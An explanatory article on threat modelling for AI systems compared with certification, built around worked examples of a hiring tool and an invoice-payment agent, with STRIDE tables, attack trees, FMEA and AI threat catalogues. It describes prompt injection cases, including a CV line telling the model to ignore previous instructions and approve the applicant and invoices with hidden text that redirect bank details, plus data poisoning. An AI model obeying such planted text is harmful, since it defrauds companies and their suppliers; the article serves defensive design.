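# Threat modelling for AI systems compared with formal security certification

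## Threats, threat models, assessments and certificates

Threat modelling is a way of analysing a computer system, often while it is still being designed, to find out how it could be harmed and what its makers should do about it. Security certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a defined object, such as one version of a product, meets a defined standard. Both produce documents about a system's security, and a buyer or regulator may come across either when the system contains artificial intelligence. The few terms needed to compare them are mostly older than the AI systems in question.

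### The basic terms

A company might hire through a website where applicants open an account and upload a CV. Recruiters log in, read the CVs and mark the people they want to interview.

An *asset* is anything the company values and could lose or see damaged. The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes intangible things such as reputation, along with buildings, data and machines. The hiring site's assets include the CVs and the accuracy of the interview list. An *adversary* is a person, group, organisation or government that does harm or intends to, such as a data thief or an applicant who wants an undeserved interview.

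NIST uses *threat* broadly, for any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, including floods and typing errors. In the narrower sense that suits the study of attacks, a threat is something an adversary, or the AI system itself, could do that would harm an asset. For example, the thief could register as an applicant, open their own CV and change the number at the end of the web address to call up someone else's. This threat succeeds only if the site has a *vulnerability*, a weakness that an adversary can exploit. Here the weakness would be that the server checks whether visitors have logged in but not whether the CV they request is their own. The *failure mode* is the specific way the system goes wrong if the threat succeeds. In this case, the server sends the thief a stranger's CV.

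NIST points out that one threat can exploit several vulnerabilities and that several threats can exploit the same one. For example, a rival firm collecting the names of job-seekers could exploit the same missing check as the thief.

A *control* is a mechanism that prevents, detects or limits a failure. The company could make the server check whether each CV belongs to the person requesting it, or raise an alarm when one account requests hundreds of files. The *required response* is what the system must do when the threat occurs, stated precisely enough to test. For the thief, it might be that when an applicant requests another person's CV, the server refuses, sends no part of the file and records the attempt. A programmer could replace one control with another without changing the required response. "Protect applicants' data" is too vague to be a required response, because no test could show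 whether the site had done it.

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. For example, there is one between the visitor's browser and the company's server, because anyone can send anything from a browser.

NIST describes risk as typically combining the likelihood of a harmful event with the size of the harm. *Residual risk* is the portion that remains once the security measures are in place, and someone should accept it. The ownership check doesn't stop a recruiter from selling CVs, so the company might cap each recruiter's downloads and have a director accept the remaining risk. This risk changes because adversaries alter their timing, targets or methods when they notice a control, which NIST calls threat shifting.

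### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners, describes the activity as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about security and privacy. It organises the work around four questions:

- What are we working on? The team draws or describes the system, or the part of it now in hand.
- What can go wrong? The team looks for threats to what it has drawn.
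- What are we going to do about it? Each threat gets a decision, which may be a new control.
- Did we do a good enough job? The team looks back over the analysis and what came of it.

Threat modelling works on a representation of the system, such as a diagram or description, so a team can do it before any code exists, but an error in the representation can pass into the results.

The four questions are deliberately plain. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, the security consultant Adam Shostack (2024) traces their wording to work between 2006 and 2014 and says they apply even to walking across a busy street. He prefers "What are we working on?" to "What are we building?" because "building" draws in everything that already exists, where changes cost most. "What can go wrong?" lets people take part without having learned a specialist checklist such as STRIDE.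 "What are we going to do about it?" leaves room for more than repairs, since a team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. In one of his examples, a sign-up process collects pictures of identity documents that the company never uses again, and the sensible answer is to stop collecting them.

Practitioners differ a little over the last question. Shostack asks, "Did we do a good job?" He explains that his colleagues on the Manifesto wrote "good enough" with newcomers in mind. He sees some benefit in that version, but he thinks it takes attention away from the long term because nobody can easily say what good enough would be. In both versions, "we" are the people who did the modelling. They can draw on outside evidence, such as the penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) and incident reports that Shostack mentions, but the four questions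 do not themselves require an outsider to check anything.

Teams often record their answers in a *threat table*, where each row covers one threat and gives at least its failure mode and required response. The row for the CV thief would list the altered web address, the failure mode (the thief sees a stranger's CV) and the required response (the server refuses the request). The Manifesto favours "continuous refinement over a single delivery", so on its view a team should expect to revise the table as the system changes.

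### What AI changes

Suppose the company now adds a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. The hiring software sends the model a single prompt containing the instruction "score whether this CV meets our requirements" and the text of a CV. An applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. If the model complies, the applicant has carried out a *prompt injection*, an attack that places instructions in material an AI model reads so that the model follows them.

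The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a careless site runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats the text as a command. An LLM has no such separation, because the instruction and the CV are both text from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can make prompt injection harder by training the model to give priority to its instructions or by marking the CV as data, but David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent it completely. In the terms above, the prompt contains a trust boundary that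 the model does not enforce.

Testing is also harder. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* says that threat modelling developed around systems that behave predictably, whereas generative AI can produce different outputs from the same input. A tester can check once that the server refuses to release a CV and expect the same result while the code and settings stay the same. But a model that ignores the hidden line in one run may obey it in another, so testers repeat the attack and report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal.

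Microsoft notes that a behaviour which occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment. It advises teams to prioritise threats by severity alone and use likelihood to inform the response, whereas NIST's guide ranks threats by likelihood and impact together. Microsoft's example assumes billions of interactions a day, more than any hiring site will handle. But an adversary who can submit a CV repeatedly may need only one success, so the advice is also somewhat relevant at a small scale.

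So far the model only returns a score, and the worst result is a wasted interview or an unfair shortlist. More harm is possible if the company lets it read the recruiters' mailbox, search the applicant database and send invitations. It then becomes an *AI agent*, a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) adds that such systems pursue goals without constant human intervention. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) warned, in a notice asking for advice on securing agents, that they can affect real-world systems and may be open to hijacking. An attacker could now use the hidden line in the CV to tell the agent to email every other CV to an outside address. David C's rule for the worst case is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to all the agent's tools.

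He therefore prefers controls outside the model, in ordinary code that behaves the same way every time. He endorses reducing a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing, so an agent reading an applicant's CV could do only what the applicant could do. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends narrow tool permissions and human confirmation of high-risk actions, and acknowledges that the extra controls and reviews take time and effort.

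An agent can also do harm without an adversary, for instance by misreading a recruiter's request and deleting the wrong records, so the definition of a threat has to include the AI system itself.

The break with older practice is easy to overstate. Microsoft claims that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely, whereas some risk always remains in AI systems. But NIST was already defining residual risk for ordinary information systems in 2012, and accepting a risk is one of Shostack's standard options. Varying output is also only part of the problem, since a model that gave identical answers on every run could still obey the hidden line every time. Older weaknesses remain too. The theft that relies on an altered web address does not require AI, and ANSI notes that agents share some risks with other software, including faulty authentication.

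### Who makes the claim, and about what

Someone deciding whether to trust the hiring agent might be given any of three documents. For each one, they can ask who makes the claim, what object it is about, who has checked it, and how long it holds.

A *research baseline* is a threat model that accompanies a prototype or study as a starting point for analysis. For example, a university group might build a prototype hiring agent and publish a threat table with it. The group's claims are about its prototype or the general design behind it. Other researchers may have reviewed the argument, but nobody has independently checked any deployment, such as a company's installation of the agent.

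A *production security assessment* examines a deployed system in its real configuration, through testing, code review or audit. The company's security staff, or a firm it hires, might attack the live agent as it runs with its actual mailbox, permissions and model version. The assessors report what they found in that configuration on those dates. NIST describes any risk assessment as "bounded in time" because systems, threats and surroundings change, and production security assessments are limited for the same reason.

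In *certification*, the supplier typically claims that the agent meets a published standard, and an independent body examines the claim and issues a certificate. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, supports such certificates. The certificate applies to the object it defines, which may not include everything the company has connected to the agent.

| | Research baseline | Production security assessment | Certification |
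|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim? | Researchers | Internal or outside assessors | The supplier, then an independent body |
| About what object? | A prototype, study or general design | A deployed system as configured | The object the certificate defines |
| Checked by whom? | Perhaps reviewers of the research; nobody checks a deployment | The assessors, who may or may not be independent | The independent body, against a standard |
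| Valid for how long? | No set term; it reflects the design at publication | Tied to the configuration and dates of the work | The period and conditions the scheme sets |

The decision to switch the agent on is separate from all of these. For US federal systems, NIST calls this decision an authorisation to operate. A senior official approves the system and explicitly accepts the risk of running it, based on an agreed set of controls. In the hiring company, the director who accepted the risk of a dishonest recruiter might make that decision.

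## How a threat table is built

Researchers writing a baseline and a company preparing to switch on an agent can both use a threat table, and they build it in much the same way. The usual steps are:

1. Draw the system as a data-flow diagram.
2. Mark the trust boundaries.
3. Generate candidate threats from the diagram.
4. Write a failure mode for each threat worth keeping.
5. Write the required response.
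6. Name the control that will deliver the response, the test that will check it and the person who owns it.
7. Record the residual risk.

Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, gives a shorter version in which the team also assesses each threat's impact and likelihood before planning countermeasures. Le expects teams to repeat the steps, because the later ones tend to reveal parts of the system missing from the diagram.

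Suppose a manufacturer has an AI agent that reads e-mails from its suppliers and prepares payments. Criminals already deceive people who do this job, typically by writing in a supplier's name and asking the company to send future payments to a new bank account. This fraud is a form of business e-mail compromise. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts losses from business e-mail compromise at $3 billion in 2025.

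### Drawing the system

A data-flow diagram shows where data comes from, where it rests and what handles it. It has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the team's control, processes are running programs, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows carry data between the others. The manufacturer's diagram has thirteen elements:

- three external entities: the supplier, the accounts clerk and the bank
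- two processes: the agent, and a payment service made of ordinary code that carries out the agent's requests
- two data stores: a supplier register, which holds bank details, phone numbers and open orders, and a payment log
- six data flows: one between the supplier and the agent, one between the agent and the payment service, and one between the service and each of the register, the log, the clerk and the bank

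This is a small system. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, puts a typical diagram at between 10 and 150 elements.

*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives some rules for catching mistakes in a sketch of the system. Data should not appear from nowhere or vanish, so each store needs a reader and a writer. If a first sketch shows entries being written to the payment log but nobody reading them, the team has to ask who does. Data also can't go directly from a person to a disk. If the clerk corrects a phone number, some process has to write it to the register, and an attacker may be able to misuse that process too.

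Another rule allows a team to merge similar elements inside one trust boundary, so the agent is a single element here, made up of a mail reader, a prompt and a language model. Merging them hides the trust boundary inside the prompt. The model does not enforce that boundary, so the team needs another that the team can enforce. The team draws one between the agent and the payment service, in addition to the one between the supplier and the agent. The clerk and the bank are also outside the payment service's boundary, while the register and the log are inside it.

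With the boundary there, the service can't trust a request merely because the company's own agent sent it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) illustrates the risk with a threat model for an e-mail assistant. The attacker only needs to be able to send the user an e-mail or a calendar invitation, which may be enough to cause an action the user never requested or to alter one that the user did request.

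### Generating candidate threats

Microsoft used to ask its product teams to look at their diagrams and brainstorm. According to Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, this worked a lot better with some structure. The structure came from Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, who sorted threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE. Their paper appeared in an internal Microsoft journal, and Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, notes that it stayed out of public view for more than a decade. In the payment system, the categories might look like this:

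- **Spoofing** is impersonating someone or something. A stranger writes in a supplier's name.
- **Tampering** is changing data or code without authority. Someone alters an account number in the register.
- **Repudiation** is doing something and then plausibly denying it. A clerk approves a payment and later says that a colleague did it.
- **Information disclosure** is exposing data to someone with no right to see it. The agent sends one supplier another supplier's prices.
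- **Denial of service** is making a system unavailable or slow. Thousands of junk invoices hold up the real ones.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining powers without authorisation. An e-mail gets the agent to approve a payment that only a clerk may approve.

In *STRIDE-per-element*, the team takes each element of the diagram in turn and considers only the categories that tend to matter for that kind of element. With the chart that Hernan and colleagues use, the payment diagram produces 42 cells:

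| Kind of element | Categories to consider | Elements | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Process | All six | 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 6 | 6 × 3 = 18 |
| **Total** | | **13** | **42** |

Each cell is a question, such as "How could someone tamper with the supplier register?" Some cells have no interesting answer and others have several, so the finished table can have fewer or more than 42 rows. The team needn't spend equal time on every cell. Hernan and colleagues give more effort to the more exposed data flows. They would spend less on a flow wholly inside a trust boundary, like the one between the payment service and the register, but wouldn't ignore it, because anything can fail.

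The total of 42 depends on which chart a team uses and how it draws the diagram. Shostack also considers repudiation for data stores that are logs, since someone who wants to deny an action may attack the record of it. Including that threat would make 43 cells. A chart in *Final Architecture Specification of security, privacy, and incentive mechanisms* (2009) assigns repudiation to every data store, which would make 44. The engineers on that project found the chart a poor fit for their system, so they added spoofing to the data flows and moved repudiation there. The payment diagram also counts traffic in both directions as one flow, so a team that drew a separate arrow for each direction would have more cells.

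Some variation is to be expected given where the chart came from. Shostack traces the per-element method to an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities by two colleagues. He says it focuses on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he doesn't claim that it applies everywhere. There is no particular reason to expect it to fit a language model as well as it fits Windows. Other authors have since compiled threat catalogues for AI.

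In *STRIDE-per-interaction*, the team works through exchanges between elements instead. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, define an interaction as an origin, a destination and what passes between them. One interaction in the payment system is the agent asking the service to change a supplier's account number. A team looking at the elements separately might conclude that nobody can impersonate the agent or alter the service's code. A team looking at the interaction would also ask what the service should do when the genuine agent sends it a well-formed but harmful request, which is closer to how prompt injection causes harm. The drawback is a larger reference chart, which has given the method a reputation for suiting experts, although Mbaka and Tuma found no significant difference between student teams using the two variants.

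### Writing one row

The team next considers how an attacker could tamper with the supplier register. One way that doesn't require breaking into it is to send the agent an invoice with a hidden line saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent has permission to request such changes, so it may pass the new account number to the payment service. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting agents while they run, describes nearly the same attack, in which hidden text in an invoice causes a financial assistant to replace a vendor's bank account with the attacker's.

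This threat becomes row T1. It belongs under tampering because Kohnfelder and Garg include "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly" in that category. Another team might file it under spoofing, since the e-mail pretends to come from the supplier, or under elevation of privilege. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that the categories overlap a great deal, and Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to worry much about the terminology. The categories mainly help a team find threats, so the choice of category matters less once the threat is on the list.

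The failure mode has to be specific. In T1, the agent changes a supplier's bank details, and the company's next payment to that supplier goes to the attacker. "The attacker compromises the agent" would leave a tester with nothing definite to look for.

The payment service must reject the change unless a person confirms it through a separate channel. If that check is unavailable, the service rejects the change and logs the attempt.

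A separate channel is one that the author of the e-mail doesn't control. The clerk might phone the supplier on the number already in the register. Replying to the e-mail or calling a number printed on the new invoice wouldn't count. The second sentence of the response covers times when no clerk is at work or the confirmation software has crashed. If nobody specifies this case, a programmer might let changes through so that suppliers get paid on time, and an attacker would then only have to wait for an outage or cause one. The principle that applies here is "fail closed", one of the older design principles that Hernan and colleagues list.

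"Use input filtering" would be a poor entry in this column because it names a control without saying what must happen to the bank details. An input filter examines incoming e-mails and blocks those that seem to contain instructions for the model. It may be well worth having, but a tester could confirm that it is running and blocks 99 hostile e-mails out of 100, and the row would look complete even though the remaining e-mail could still redirect a payment. The entry also fixes the mechanism before anyone has considered whether the agent needs the power to request bank changes at all.

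A control can work as designed while the system fails. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographic signatures to protect payment orders. Injected text influenced the agent's decisions before the signing step, so the resulting order could carry a valid signature without reflecting what the user wanted. The system would have passed if the threat table's required response had been "sign every payment order".

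Once the team has decided how to respond to a threat, it can choose a control. In Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), the team likewise decides that a threat needs mitigation before selecting one. Shostack gives four options in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard mitigation, use a unique mitigation with caution, or accept the risk in line with company policy.

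*A2AS* lists four controls for its invoice attack. One makes the agent read-only, which amounts to a redesign. Another puts tags around the invoice to mark it as untrusted, and a third tells the agent to treat such content with suspicion. Both depend on the model behaving as intended. The fourth is a policy, such as requiring human confirmation for bank accounts and other sensitive values. Removing the agent's power to request bank changes would eliminate T1, but clerks would have to type in every genuine change. The manufacturer decides to keep the power and have the payment service hold each change in a queue until a clerk records a phone call to the supplier.

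STRIDE is of limited help in choosing countermeasures. Hernan and colleagues point out that each category corresponds to a security property, so a tampering threat calls for something that protects integrity. Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues (2025) say more bluntly in *ISADM* that STRIDE doesn't help develop countermeasures. They connect each diagram element to techniques in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour, and then to defences in a related catalogue called D3FEND. The two positions are close, because knowing that integrity needs protection narrows the search for a countermeasure, but a programmer still has to devise a specific one.

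The test follows from the required response. A tester could send the agent 200 e-mails containing different versions of the hidden instruction, record no phone calls, and compare the register before and after. Suppose the agent requests a change in response to 60 of them. The attack success rate is 30 per cent if the attacker's goal is to make the agent request a change, but T1 still passes if the register hasn't changed. The tester can also bypass the model, whose output varies, and send harmful requests straight to the payment service. Finally, the tester switches off the queue and checks that the service refuses each change and logs it.

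The row's owner should be someone who can keep the response working. For T1 this is probably the finance manager, because the code is useless if clerks record phone calls they never made. The residual risk includes these false records and an attacker who has taken over the supplier's phone line. *A2AS* also cautions that employees can't guarantee oversight of invoice details at scale. If clerks had to check every field of every invoice, they would soon click through without looking. Suppliers presumably change banks much less often than they send invoices, so a rule limited to bank changes would require far fewer checks.

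### The payment agent's table

The complete table might have eight rows. Each would also need a test and an owner, as T1 has.

| Row | Threat | Failure mode | Required response | Control | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** Tampering | An e-mail carries instructions to the agent | The agent changes a supplier's bank details | The service refuses the change unless a person confirms it through a separate channel; if that check is unavailable, it refuses and logs the attempt | Queue that holds changes until a clerk has phoned the supplier | The attacker controls the supplier's phone, or the clerk skips the call |
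| **T2** Tampering | An e-mail contains a false "correction" to an invoice total | The agent drafts a payment for the wrong amount | The service refuses any draft that exceeds the matching order and alerts a clerk | Comparison with open orders in the register | A false total stays below the value of the order |
| **T3** Spoofing | Another program on the company's network poses as the agent | The service accepts a draft that the agent never made | The service refuses and logs every request without the agent's valid credential | Signed requests | Someone steals the credential |
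| **T4** Information disclosure | An e-mail asks the agent for another supplier's prices | The agent includes them in its acknowledgement | No acknowledgement contains data about any supplier except its addressee | Fixed template that the agent cannot extend | Someone else reads the addressee's mail |
| **T5** Repudiation | A clerk approves a false invoice and later denies it | The company cannot show who approved the payment | The service sends no payment until the log holds the clerk's identity, the amount and the time | Individual logins and a log that clerks cannot edit | A clerk uses a colleague's unlocked computer |
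| **T6** Denial of service | One sender floods the agent with invoices | Genuine invoices wait past their due dates | During a flood of 10,000 e-mails from one sender, the agent processes other senders' invoices within one working day | Limit on e-mails per sender | The attacker uses many addresses |
| **T7** Elevation of privilege | An e-mail tells the agent to approve its own draft | A payment leaves without a clerk's approval | The service refuses every approval from the agent's account | Separate permissions for drafting and approving | A clerk approves a draft without reading it |
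| **T8** No adversary | The agent mistakes a reminder for a new invoice | The company pays the same invoice twice | The service refuses a further payment on a fully paid order unless a clerk confirms it | Check against the payment log | The two invoices cite different orders |

T2 and T7 resemble two attacks in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026). In the first, a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false correction changes the recorded total, so the agent uses the right tool and recipient but calculates the wrong amount. T1's control would not stop this, because the bank details are correct. In the second, injected text makes the agent abandon a transfer and use its bill-paying tool instead. Limits on what each account may do are more useful against that kind of switch.

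Some entries contain business decisions. T6 accepts a delay of one working day. A security specialist can't work out that figure from the diagram, but without one nobody could tell from a test whether the system had passed. In T2, the company has decided to tolerate small overpayments within the value of an order. If it required an exact match, clerks would spend more time on delivery charges and rounding.

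### Combinations, accidents and timing

The table lists threats one per row and, as Le points out about STRIDE, does not show how an attacker could combine them. An *attack tree* is one way to show these combinations. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node. If each step has an estimated cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node takes the sum of its branches' costs.

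In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, and the price of a bribe rises to $80,000. The cheapest such attack then costs $60,000, because another method is now cheaper than the bribe. A control can therefore be very effective against the threat it targets but do less to protect the system as a whole.

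For the payment agent, the root might be "receive a supplier's money". One branch is an AND node that requires the attacker to change the supplier's phone number in the register and then request a change of bank details. T1 protects only the bank details. If suppliers can update their phone numbers by e-mail, the attacker does that first, waits a week and sends the second request. The clerk calls the number in the register, as T1's control requires, and the attacker answers. The team now has to extend the T1 row to contact details, and perhaps require the clerk to use a number from the original contract.

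Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) does not need an attacker. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a paper from health services research, sets out the steps. A team with varied expertise draws a flowchart of a process, identifies the failures that could occur, with their causes and effects, and scores each one. T8 could easily have come from such an exercise. FMEA also considers how easily a failure would be detected, which the threat table largely leaves out. For example, an honest supplier may well mention that it has received the same payment twice, but nobody may notice for years that the agent has been rounding amounts up.

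The scores usually run from 1 to 10 and cover severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), with a higher detection score for a failure that is harder to notice. Their product is the *risk priority number*, or RPN:

RPN = S × O × D

Say the agent occasionally confuses two suppliers and sends one of them a payment large enough to threaten the company's survival. The team scores this 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, for an RPN of 10 × 2 × 5 = 100. The agent also sometimes enters wrong due dates, which annoys suppliers and costs some late fees. This gets 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, describes the common practice of working first on the problem with the largest RPN, which here gives the company no reason to fix one before the other.

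The usual objection is that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank failures without measuring the distances between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Quality Digest calls multiplying the scores mathematically invalid because it assumes distances that the scale doesn't have.

Changing the severity scores can change the ranking even if their order stays the same. If the team squares each severity score, the confused payment gets 100 × 2 × 5 = 1,000 and the wrong date gets 25 × 5 × 4 = 500. If it uses square roots instead, the confused payment gets about 32 and the wrong date gets about 45, so the wrong date ranks higher. The confused payment is the more severe failure on the original scale and on both alternatives, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

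In April 2019, the American and German automotive industry groups AIAG and VDA published a joint FMEA handbook that dropped the RPN. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, an action priority table replaced it. The team looks up the combination of severity, occurrence and detection scores to find a high, medium or low priority. If the priority is high, the team must identify an action or improve its controls. The table gives most weight to severity, so two failures with the same RPN can receive different priorities. People still have to judge the scores, and somebody had to decide which priority each combination receives, but those decisions are now visible in the table and open to argument.

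Security teams have had a similar problem with DREAD, which scores threats for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Shostack recalls that Microsoft adopted it because threat modelling "obviously" needed a way to manage risk. He objects that it adds numbers without defining their scales and can make a judgement look like the output of an algorithm. Ranking the payment agent's threats by severity and writing down the reasons would be simpler, and is close to Microsoft's later advice for AI systems.

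System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is useful for finding failures of timing and coordination. The analyst lists the commands that one part of a system gives another and looks for conditions that make them unsafe. A command may do harm if it is missing, is given in the wrong circumstances, comes too early, too late or out of order, or stops too soon or continues too long.

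One command in the payment system is "release this payment". Suppose a clerk approves a payment at 10:00. At 10:05 a colleague confirms a genuine change to the supplier's bank details but mistypes the account number. At 10:10 the service releases the payment using the new details, which the clerk never saw. There is no attacker, the agent has made no mistake, and the service has followed its rules. A required response for this case would be to cancel earlier approvals whenever the bank details change. None of the eight rows covers this case, because they treat approvals and bank changes separately.

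### The claim a finished table supports

A threat table supports a conditional claim. If the diagram matches the system, the assumptions hold and the controls work, then the system handles the failures in the table. In symbols, with *D*, *A* and *C* for the three conditions and *T* for the set of rows:

*D* and *A* and *C* ⇒ the system gives the required response to every threat in *T*

The claim can be quite strong for the threats in *T*, especially if someone has tested every response, but it does not cover threats outside *T*. No step of the method shows that *T* is complete. Filling in all 42 cells shows only that the team considered certain categories for the elements it drew.

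Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove a design secure, and that components which each resist spoofing may still be open to it when combined. In their example, they analyse the data flows, data stores and processes of a system that collects sales figures. They miss that a salesperson could submit the same figures twice, perhaps to win a trip to Hawaii. They notice this only when they later turn to a published checklist, although replaying a valid message was already a well-known attack.

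Shostack recommends a review to check that the final diagram reflects the final code, that the team has considered the relevant STRIDE categories for each element, and that every threat has a mitigation. These checks find discrepancies between the table, the diagram and the code. They are less likely to find an attack that nobody on the team has imagined, so Schneier suggests giving an attack tree to someone else, and perhaps repeating this over several months. He says there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack, even after this process.

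The assumptions are worth writing down in a separate list. Mbaka and Tuma define them as statements about the system that may or may not be true, and teams make them while drawing the diagram and afterwards. T1 relies on the assumptions that the phone number in the register belongs to the supplier and that the clerk really calls it. Neither assumption appears in the diagram, and a change in office routine could make the second one false without any change to the software.

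If a thief steals money from the manufacturer, investigators can start by checking the table's conditions. They may find that staff had connected the agent to a second payment tool that the diagram omits, that a phone company had transferred a supplier's number to the thief, or that the queue had a bug. If all the conditions held and the system gave every required response, the thief must have used a route missing from the table.

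## Published threat tables for AI systems

Most companies keep their threat tables private, but researchers, standards groups and some software makers publish theirs. The manufacturer with the payment agent could read several before drawing its own diagram. A published table is good evidence of which threats its authors considered and what they proposed to do about them, but much weaker evidence of how any working system behaves. The tables have different columns, and most name mitigations without stating a required response.

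### From failure modes to threats

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft, 2019) lists ways that attackers can make machine-learning systems fail, along with failures that need no attacker. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) builds guidance for security reviews around that paper. Kumar's group used "failure mode" for attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from. In a threat table, data poisoning is a threat, and the failure mode is whatever the model then gets wrong.

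For each attack, Marshall and colleagues give a description, mitigations, a severity and a similar older kind of attack. In one example, an attacker submits legitimate antivirus software as malware, so that a malware detector learns to block it and customers lose their protection. The guidance rates this kind of poisoning as critical and recommends daily checks for unusual changes in the training data. It doesn't specify how large a change should raise an alarm or whether training must then stop, so a tester couldn't tell whether a system had passed. The few mitigations listed under "response actions" have the same gap. One is to issue an alert when several classifiers disagree widely about an input.

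The guidance works better as a list of questions for a design review, such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" A team that can't answer is probably missing a control.

The word "certified" has a second meaning in this literature. One mitigation produces a certificate for a given model and input, which mathematically guarantees that no attack can push the error above a certain value. An algorithm issues this certificate, and it does not cover the surrounding software or the people who run it.

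Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani gave failure modes a larger role in STRIDE-AI, which they introduced in 2021. According to course slides from Khalifa University, the team starts with its assets, which include training data, the model's parameters and its outputs. It asks how each asset could fail, which security property the failure would violate and which STRIDE category threatens that property. For example, an attacker could swap the labels in a training set so that they no longer match the items they describe. This failure violates the data's integrity, the property that tampering threatens.

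Starting from assets can reveal threats that a data-flow diagram misses. The thirteen elements in the payment diagram don't include the agent's training data, so none of the 42 cells covers threats to it. If the manufacturer had trained the agent on its old invoices, and a supplier had padded its bills for years, the agent might have learned to treat padded bills as normal.

The threat records in the slides have fields for the target, risk, attack techniques and countermeasures. In one record, an attacker eavesdrops on the connection that carries training data from a set of sensors. The countermeasure, encrypting the traffic, is a control. A required response might be that the sensors send nothing over an unencrypted connection, which would also cover the case where encryption fails and the software falls back to sending data unencrypted.

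The slides also illustrate Shostack's complaint that DREAD's scales are undefined. They describe discoverability as the likelihood that an attacker will know about a vulnerability, so a high score should mean the vulnerability is easy to find. Yet the worked example gives its highest score, a 5, to an attack that is "Difficult to discover by testing the model".

### Catalogues and methods for agents

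MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, grouping techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, and links them to case studies and general mitigations. Two teams can use an entry to check that they mean the same attack. But the right response to an attack depends on the system, so a general catalogue can't supply it. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) points out that ATLAS also has no steps for carrying out an assessment.

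OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has published two threat lists for AI agents. The first appeared in early 2025 with fifteen threats, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and attacks that overwhelm human reviewers. The second is a Top 10 for agentic applications, which ranges from goal hijacking to rogue agents. Both lists include mitigations for their entries, but a team still has to adapt these to its own system.

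MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents

The team looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers. For the payment agent, one cross-layer threat is a false entry in the supplier register, which starts in the data layer and causes harm when money leaves the company. MAESTRO lists suggested mitigations for each layer, but again gives no response for a particular system. Researchers have measured how far STRIDE-based and MAESTRO-based catalogues overlap. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, draws on such catalogues.

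*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, labelled A, for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. ASTRIDE is also a program that generates a threat model from an architecture diagram. Three AI models that can interpret images each propose threats, and a fourth combines the proposals into a list that gives each threat's category, affected component, description and recommended mitigation.

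The new category is convenient, but it describes how an attack gets in, while most of the STRIDE categories describe what the attack does. Row T1, in which an e-mail leads the agent to change a supplier's bank details, would fit under both A and tampering. A team that filed it only under A might concentrate on the e-mail and neglect the register. The evidence for the program is also limited. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 automatically generated records, holding back a sixth for testing. Good results on the test records would show that the models can reproduce the labels in synthetic diagrams, but not that they can find the threats to a real agent.

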